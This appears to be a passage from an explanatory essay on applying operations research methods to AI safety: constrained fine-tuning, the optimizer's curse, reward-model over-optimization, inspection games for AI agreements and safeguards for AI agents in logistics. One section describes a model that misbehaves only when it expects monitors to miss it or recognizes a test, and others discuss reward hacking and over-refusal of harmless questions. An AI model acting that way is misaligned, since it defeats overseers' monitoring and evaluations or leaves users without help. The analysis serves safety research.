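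Their second argument is that penalty weights are hard to tune. They trained a small classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers, spread over six orders of magnitude, first as penalty weights and then as step sizes for a multiplier:

| | Penalty weights | Multiplier step sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Within one point of the 70% target | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
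| The misses | 14 too low, 6 too high | 5 too small to get there in time |
| Accuracy at or nearest the target | 74% | 84% |

A weight of 1 gave an average of only 54%, and the six larger weights all gave 75% or more. The paper acknowledges that a finer search might find a weight between 1 and 2.15 that hits the target. The experiment therefore shows that step sizes are much easier to choose than weights, but it doesn't rule out a good weight. In another test, finding a weight that removed about half of a network's parameters took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can reach such a target in one.

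The multiplier added 5.2% to the running time of the classification task and 1.6% to that of the task of removing parameters. These jobs took only about five seconds and eight minutes, and the difference in the shorter one was no larger than the usual variation between runs. The overhead should be a smaller share of the running time for bigger models, since the extra arithmetic stays the same. For someone fine-tuning a language model, the separate safety labels and cost model that *Safe RLHF* needs to adjust the multiplier are a larger expense.

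A third argument is that stated limits make developers more accountable. Lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning, even if it makes the model less safe, whereas raising a stated limit is a visible decision that others can check and contest. Companies might be reluctant to state limits for that reason, although this is speculation.

Ramirez and colleagues discuss five objections to their position:

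- A penalty may describe the problem better when the goal is a preference or has no clear threshold. They agree, and limit their claim to firm requirements.
- Fixed penalties are practical, because they work with standard training programs. They reply that multipliers can keep most of the same program.
- Fixed penalties are often good enough. They reply that an acceptable trade-off is still different from meeting a requirement.
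- Constrained training is hard. It relies on noisy estimates, and it may oscillate or diverge. They reply that training with a penalty is just as noisy and moves the difficulty into the choice of weight.
- A model may meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data. They reply that penalties do no better.

For chatbots, the objection about preferences has the most force. Refusing a harmless medical question also fails the person who asked, so for many topics a developer may want to weigh harm against usefulness instead of setting a limit on harm. Only a few kinds of answers, such as help with weapons, clearly call for a limit. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, with its short list of hard constraints, has roughly this structure.

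The claim that penalties are good enough also has support. When training includes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the right fixed weight in theory produces the same model as a constraint would. A developer who expects to train many versions anyway can correct the weight between versions, so finding it in a single run is less valuable.

Constrained training is difficult partly because it lacks convenient tools. Ramirez and colleagues note that most people doing ordinary training use an optimizer called Adam with few adjustments. They concede that constrained methods have no equivalent and that having to tune new settings for every problem "discourages adoption". Since they advocate constraints, their concession is good evidence that convenience explains much of the preference for fixed penalties.

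### Two research communities

OR and AI researchers also publish in different places and reward different things. According to the Computing Community Consortium, participants in the 2021 workshop named these obstacles:

- Vocabulary. AI researchers say "reinforcement learning" where OR researchers say "approximate dynamic programming", and even "model" has different meanings.
- Publication. AI researchers publish small ideas quickly at conferences, while OR researchers publish larger ones slowly in journals.
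- Careers. OR departments may give little credit for conference papers when they decide on promotions, partly because they distrust the reviewing.
- Aims. AI researchers want to build intelligent agents, while OR researchers traditionally want to improve a process or understand a problem before intervening.

The workshop listed about 60 participants, mostly from universities, with a few from companies such as UPS and Gurobi. None gave OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind as an affiliation. The organizers chose whom to invite, so the list doesn't show who was interested.

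A second workshop, on trustworthy AI, took place in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared. The Computing Community Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* describes a talk by Dimitris Bertsimas on using mixed-integer programming to enforce a form of demographic parity in hospital discharges. Maria De-Arteaga warned that group fairness constraints can harm individuals when a program has guessed their group from biased data. Speakers on a panel about "human alignment" discussed medical supplies in Sierra Leone, COVID testing at Cornell University, the measurement of bias and ways to explain AI decisions to users. Peter Frazier proposed learning stakeholders' utility functions from their preferences, which is close to what a reward model does, but none of the panel's four talks concerned the training of language models.

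These barriers probably lengthened the gaps in the table, but they explain what happened later less well. If distance between the communities were the main obstacle, the methods that OR researchers brought over themselves should have spread the most. Matteo Fischetti and Juan Pablo Vielma did this for verification, yet it is the method furthest from use on chatbots. No OR researchers did the same for constrained fine-tuning, but Dai, Pan and colleagues, like Achiam and colleagues before them, could take what they needed from Altman's book.

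Differences in standards of proof may have mattered more. OR papers often lead with a theorem, while AI researchers pay attention to benchmarks. Sven Koenig, who closed the first workshop, observed that competitions easily influence the AI community. Adversarial training and verification each gained a public ranking of methods. However, some participants worried that a benchmark culture leads people to keep solving the same problems. A benchmark also needs continuing interest, and OpenAI no longer maintains Safety Gym.

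### Absorbed under other names

AI researchers may have absorbed the methods and stopped using the old names, in which case the spread only looked slow. The INFORMS fellows surveyed by Wiberg and colleagues may be right that OR methods are fundamental to better AI algorithms, even if no alignment researcher mentions OR. Participants in the 2021 workshop credited OR with stochastic gradient descent, convex optimization and the dynamic programming methods used to solve MDPs. The credit is generous for stochastic gradient descent, which grew out of work by two statisticians, Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro. Workshop participants also noted that companies advertise AI more than OR, although their AI products sometimes contain OR components.

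An even better example is OpenAI's early RLHF experiments on language models, from 2019, in which the program automatically adjusted the penalty for drifting from the starting model to keep the drift near a target. The penalty works like a multiplier on a constraint, but building it didn't require consulting an OR textbook. Reviewers may also classify such work by its purpose instead of its method. O'Brien and colleagues list an area called "mitigating harmful outputs" under ethics, and one of its two example papers is apparently *Safe RLHF*.

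Absorption therefore partly explains why the documents don't mention OR, and it means that counting names understates OR's influence. The gap in practice remains, because the 2019 method kept drift, rather than harm, at a target level. If anything, the example makes the gap more puzzling, since engineers at a leading company had already built the necessary mechanism for another purpose. Developers may, however, limit harm this way without saying so.

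### Passed over for harder problems

Another possible explanation is that alignment researchers knew about constraints and worst-case methods but passed them over because these methods do not address deception or wrongly specified goals. Anthropic describes the problem by comparing R, the score available in training, with R*, the score a perfect judge would give. A capable model may learn to predict the difference between them, and training on R can then teach it to exploit the errors in R. A constraint adds a second score, for harm, which has its own errors, and tuning the constraint's weight perfectly does not correct them.

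Deception also undermines statistical estimates. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of its tasks and a monitor misses 1% of misbehaviour. If the two are independent, misbehaviour goes undetected in one task in 10,000, but the rate rises to one in 100 if the model misbehaves only when it can tell that the monitor will miss it. Anthropic warns that a monitor's failures may be concentrated in the cases where the model acts maliciously. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, a rare-event estimate from that test would also be far too low.

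The expert survey fits this reading, since evaluating deception and scheming ranked third and monitoring AI agents fourth, far above formal verification. The agendas that Arb Research describes also fit, since many of them aim to detect hidden goals or read a model's internal state.

The objection that these methods do not solve deception can explain why people worried about future systems put their research elsewhere, but not why companies train current chatbots without them. RLHF does not solve deception either, yet every leading developer uses it or something similar. The immediate problem with current chatbots is ordinary harmful answers, and a limit on their frequency would be useful. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time workers adjust the behaviour of current models, compared with 20 to 70 who work on the safety of reinforcement learning. The larger group has probably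 kept to fixed penalties because they are convenient and adequate.

Forecasts of rare failures show that both groups pay attention to mathematics from other fields when it answers a question they already have. Jones and colleagues based their forecasts on extreme value theory. Within months, O'Brien and colleagues cited those forecasts as an example of research in their top-ranked area, which covers predicting what larger models will be able to do.

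## Where the methods remain underused

A method is underused, rather than just slow to spread, if the problem has the form the method needs, the method has worked on a similar problem, and no leading developer or regulator is publicly known to use it. Evidence on the last point is always incomplete, because companies describe only part of how they train and test their models. Besides stated limits on harm in training, verified text filters and rare-event estimates, operations research (OR) offers three more candidates: a correction for overrated choices, games for allocating inspections, and a programme for AI agents that run physical operations.

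### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each score is unbiased but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The top score will be about 1.54 points too high on average, because a developer who chooses the highest score tends to choose the one with the luckiest error.

Smith and Winkler described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), published in *Management Science*, a leading OR journal. Harrison and March had written about similar disappointments in 1984. In Smith and Winkler's first example, three options are equally good and the expected disappointment is 0.85 points. The effect shrinks slowly as the options' true values move apart. When those values are 1 point apart, the best option is chosen 73% of the time, but the chosen option still disappoints by 0.54 points on average. The original paper gave 0.22,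 which Smith and Winkler attributed to a simulation error in their 2007 *Correction*.

The remedy is to pull every estimate towards what is typical for options of its kind:

corrected value = m + (estimate − m) × s² / (s² + e²),

where m is the average true value of such options, s is the standard deviation of their true values and e is that of the noise. With m = 0 and s = e = 1, the correction halves every estimate. The best of ten estimates then averages 2.18, and its corrected value of 1.09 equals the option's true value on average. If the options are all equally good, s is 0 and every estimate shrinks to m.

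When all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction doesn't change their order, so the developer makes the same choice but with more realistic expectations. The correction can change the choice only when some estimates are noisier than others. For example, with m = 0 and s = 1, an estimate of 3 with a noise variance of 3 shrinks to 0.75, while an estimate of 2 with a noise variance of 0.5 shrinks to 1.33 and becomes the better option.

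### Over-optimized reward models

A language model trained on a reward model's scores also chooses by noisy estimates. So does best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes best-of-n as perhaps the most widely used way to improve answers without further training.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a language model is optimized more strongly against a reward model. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and tracked its score from the large one, which they treated as the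 true score.

The true score first rose and then fell, although the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the true score followed

d × (α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the true score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and is back to zero when d is 5. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then checked it with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, d × (α − β log d). The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model had about the same effect on the true score as stopping training early.

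The optimizer's curse explains only part of this. Gao and colleagues derive the same shrinkage formula as above, without citing Smith and Winkler. If the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, the formula implies that a higher reward score always means a higher expected true score, so the curse can make gains smaller than they look but can't turn them into losses. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, and the language model then keeps lengthening its answers after extra length has stopped helping.

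*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) describes an over-trained model that, when asked for a company that gives back to the community, repeated phrases about ensuring "quality and quality". The reward model used in training scored the answer 7.1, but a larger reward model scored it −0.9.

Shrinking all scores by the same factor would leave that answer on top. New human labels would help more. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that spreading training over k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, raises the final true score by β × d × log k. This gain comes from correcting failures on unfamiliar answers and does not reduce the curse.

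### How far the correction travelled

Alignment researchers adopted both Smith and Winkler's diagnosis and their remedy. In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* presented their method on LessWrong, a forum where many people discussed AI risk. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems in alignment, cites Smith and Winkler's paper and recommends a Bayesian estimate as the remedy.

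It also gives an example in which the correction improves the choice itself. Suppose true values are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and each measurement is off by exactly +10 or −10, with equal probability. An option that measures 11 almost certainly has a true value of 1, because a true value of 21 is practically impossible. Likewise, an option that measures −8 almost certainly has a true value of 2. Someone who compares Bayesian estimates will therefore pick the second option, which is almost certainly better, even though the first has the higher measurement.

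*Embedded Agency* names two obstacles to using Bayesian estimates. They are often too hard to compute, and they can be trusted only if the range of possibilities they assume includes the truth. An answer optimized to score well may be the kind of case that this range leaves out.

Most work on reward models uses a stronger remedy, subtracting a penalty where the reward model is uncertain. Yang and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of a reward model with 70 million parameters and used it to penalize answers in best-of-n sampling, with 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The penalty reduced over-optimization considerably. Averaging several reward models also helped. However, they evaluated the results with another reward model rather than with people, and the language model had only 1.4 billion parameters.

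Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive such penalties from distributionally robust optimization. An adversary may replace the believed distribution of rewards with a worse one, but pays β for each unit of KL divergence. The resulting score is

−β × ln(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r runs over the possible rewards. Suppose five reward models give an answer scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3. The plain average is 1, so this answer beats one that all five score at 0.8. With β = 1, the first answer's robust score is −1.42, and the second answer wins. A very large β brings back the average, and a β close to 0 gives the lowest of the five scores.

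For normally distributed rewards, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Hahami and colleagues recommend this shortcut for small groups of reward models, although it can make the penalty too large. With β = 0.5, it would give the first answer a score of −4, lower than the score from any of the five models. Their paper is theoretical, and they stress that the penalty works only if the estimated uncertainty reflects how wrong the reward model is.

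Cost may have slowed adoption. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes running several reward models as prohibitively expensive when a large model learns from answers it generates during training. Several reward models can also make the same mistake. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that good ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it when their members share errors. Other researchers keep a single reward model and lower its score for unusual answers, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does for best-of-n sampling.

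Smith and Winkler's correction is not underused as a remedy for over-optimized reward models. The worst errors lack the form its formula needs, and researchers have already developed stronger versions. At least one leading developer also uses a related method. Google DeepMind trained its Gemma 3 models, released in 2025, with reward models made by averaging the weights of several others. Averaging reduces noise, but it also discards the disagreement between models that would show where the scores are uncertain.

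### Scores that decide and report

The case is stronger when a developer uses the same test to choose a version and to report how good it is. Suppose ten versions of a chatbot each give harmful answers to 2% of requests, and the developer tests each on 1,000 requests. The standard error of each measured rate is about 0.44 percentage points, so the safest-looking version will score around 1.3% on average. Publishing that figure would understate the harm by about a third, even if the developer is honest.

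In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied the same problem in systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements. When the systems chose rewrites using 16 test questions, their final scores were 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 test questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

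They also tested whether Bayesian reasoning leads to better choices. If noise is independent across rewrites, the rule is to accept the best rewrite only if its measured gain exceeds

−μ × e² / s²,

where μ is the average true effect of a rewrite, s is the standard deviation of those effects and e is that of the noise. If rewrites do 5 points of harm on average, with s = 5 and e = 10, a rewrite has to look 20 points better before it is worth keeping. A version of this rule that allowed for shared noise did no better over whole runs than always keeping the top scorer if it beat the current instructions. It ended 2.1 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible reason is that the systems reused their test questions. The current instructions had often won by luck on those questions, which already made them hard to beat.

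The correction did better at estimating progress. Across 151 runs with 16 test questions, it removed most of the average overstatement, although average errors for individual combinations of model and task still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Testing the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh questions also removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, for a tenth of the cost of the run.

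So the correction passes the test only as a way to report results. Even there, using fresh questions is usually simpler and more reliable, because it requires no assumptions about the options. Shrinkage is most useful when fresh data are expensive, for example when experts must judge every answer. Companies face this problem in product experiments, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for those at Meta. No leading developer is publicly known to correct its safety scores this way.

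### Inspection games

An inspector who can't be everywhere has to decide where to go, knowing that a violator will try to guess the choice. In 1962 Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analysed this problem for arms control, in a model in which the inspector had fewer inspections than the other side had chances to cheat. Later researchers applied such games to nuclear safeguards. In 2007 police at Los Angeles International Airport began randomizing road checkpoints and dog patrols with ARMOR, a program that Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California had built on a related model, the security game.

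The same calculation could allocate checks on data centres under an international agreement. Suppose a violator gains 3 if inspectors miss the violation and loses 5 if they catch it. If they inspect a site with probability p and always recognize a violation, the violator expects

3(1 − p) − 5p = 3 − 8p.

Cheating no longer benefits the violator once the probability p that a site is inspected reaches 3/8. With four such sites, the inspectors need an average of 4 × 3/8 = 1.5 inspections per round. They can visit one randomly chosen site in half the rounds and two in the other half. A fixed rotation with the same number of visits would fail, because the violator would know which sites would not be inspected in each round.

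Sites usually differ in importance. Suppose the gain from cheating is 3 at two of four sites and 1 at the other two, the loss from being caught is 5 everywhere, and the inspectors can make only one visit per round. If each site has a 25% chance of inspection, a violator can expect to gain 1 at a more valuable site. The inspectors can do better by solving a linear program that minimizes the violator's best expected gain. The solution is to inspect each valuable site with probability 5/14 and each of the others with probability 1/7, which reduces the violator's expected gain to at most 1/7. To eliminate the expected gain, the inspectors would need slightly more than one visit per round, or a heavier penalty.

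The number of visits needed also depends on how reliably inspections detect violations. If an inspection detects only 60% of violations, the four equal sites need 2.5 visits per round instead of 1.5. If it detects fewer than 3/8 of them, even visiting every site in every round would not deter violations. Better detection can therefore help more than additional inspectors. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of checks for international agreements on AI, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes. These layers would raise the chance of detection, and an inspection game could then be used to calculate how often to send inspectors.

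The estimates of gains and losses are the weakest part of the method. A planner can use robust optimization to plan for the worst case in a range of values. If the gain could be as high as 6, each site needs a 6/11 chance of inspection, or about 2.2 visits per round across all four sites. But a government that expects a decisive military advantage from breaking an agreement might value success at nine times the penalty. Each site would then need a 90% chance of inspection, and randomization would save very few visits.

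Secret sites are another problem, because no one can inspect a data centre until intelligence work or records of chip sales reveal it.

The model fits audits of AI developers less well at the level of whole companies, because only a handful train the most capable AI systems and a regulator with a modest staff could visit all of them. Randomization is more useful inside the companies, which may have thousands of training runs, safety tests and incident records, too many to examine closely. A regulator could examine a random sample, with higher probabilities for items where a false record would benefit the company more.

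Inspection games are useful where inspectors have a right to enter known sites but too few people to check them all. Negotiators or lawmakers have to secure that right before the games can help. The games' record in security is encouraging, but attacks on airports are so rare that it is hard to tell how many the randomized patrols prevented. No AI regulator is publicly known to use such a game to schedule inspections.

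### AI agents in logistics, hospitals and power grids

Engineers can write down the requirements for an AI agent that orders stock or assigns hospital beds. *Assured Autonomy*, the programme by Dai and colleagues that distinguishes soft penalties from hard limits, starts from this advantage. It separates semantic constraints from structural ones. Semantic constraints concern what an output is like, such as whether a message to a patient is considerate. Structural constraints determine whether a plan is possible at all, such as the limit of 30 patients in a ward with 30 beds.

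Suppose a plant has 20 units in stock and makes 30 more, and an AI agent orders a shipment of 60. The plan is infeasible, however convincing the agent's explanation, because shipments cannot exceed stock plus production. Dai and colleagues propose having an optimization program check each plan and replace any infeasible one with a feasible one. They would also log each repair, because frequent repairs suggest that the agent is no longer tracking its situation accurately.

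The programme uses generative models to produce test scenarios, such as sequences of demand and delivery times. Dai and colleagues favour flow-based models, which make one random draw and then transform it by fixed rules, so an engineer can replay any scenario exactly. They acknowledge that this does not make a system safe and that wrong rules can spread errors faster. The rest of the programme does not depend on this choice, since software can check an order for 60 units whatever kind of model produced it.

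In a stress test, an adversary would search an ambiguity set for the distribution of demand, delays and breakdowns under which the agent's policy performs worst. Planners would use past crises to choose the size of the ambiguity set, then report the policy's performance under both normal and worst-case conditions. The aim is to find combinations that rarely appear in ordinary data, such as a surge in demand during a port closure.

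After deployment, the system would monitor for signs of instability and respond in stages. In a supply chain, one sign is that orders to the factory swing much more than customer demand. If this measure crosses a threshold, ordering switches from the agent to a simple rule, such as always topping up stock to 100 units. If the problem persists, a person has to approve each commitment. Low thresholds cause false alarms and extra work for people, while high ones delay the response, so Dai and colleagues treat the thresholds as another decision to optimize. They consider a second language model an inadequate safeguard because it may miss the same problems as the first.

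The article is conceptual and reports no test of the whole design. The closest evidence it cites comes from the Beer Game, a classroom simulation in which players at different points in a supply chain order stock without seeing the whole chain. In a 2025 laboratory study, teams of AI agents had lower total costs than human teams. The results depended heavily on the information the agents shared and on limits such as budget caps, which prevented panic ordering. This supports the idea of constraining agents, but a simulated beer supply chain is very different from a hospital, and the study did not evaluate the programme's stress tests or its handover to people.

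Parts of the programme are already in use. Reliability standards require worst-case planning for power grids, whether or not AI is involved. Operators must show that the system would survive the loss of any single major component, and some studies add a second failure after operators have responded to the first. In supply chains, Dai and colleagues describe early deployments in which a language model translates a planner's request into an optimization problem and a conventional solver finds the plan.

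The programme as a whole therefore fails the test, because its established parts are not neglected and nobody has shown that the complete design works. A useful trial would run the same AI agents through the same simulated hospital or supply chain, removing one safeguard at a time. Researchers could then compare how often the agents proposed impossible plans, how much the worst crises cost, and how often the system called on people unnecessarily.
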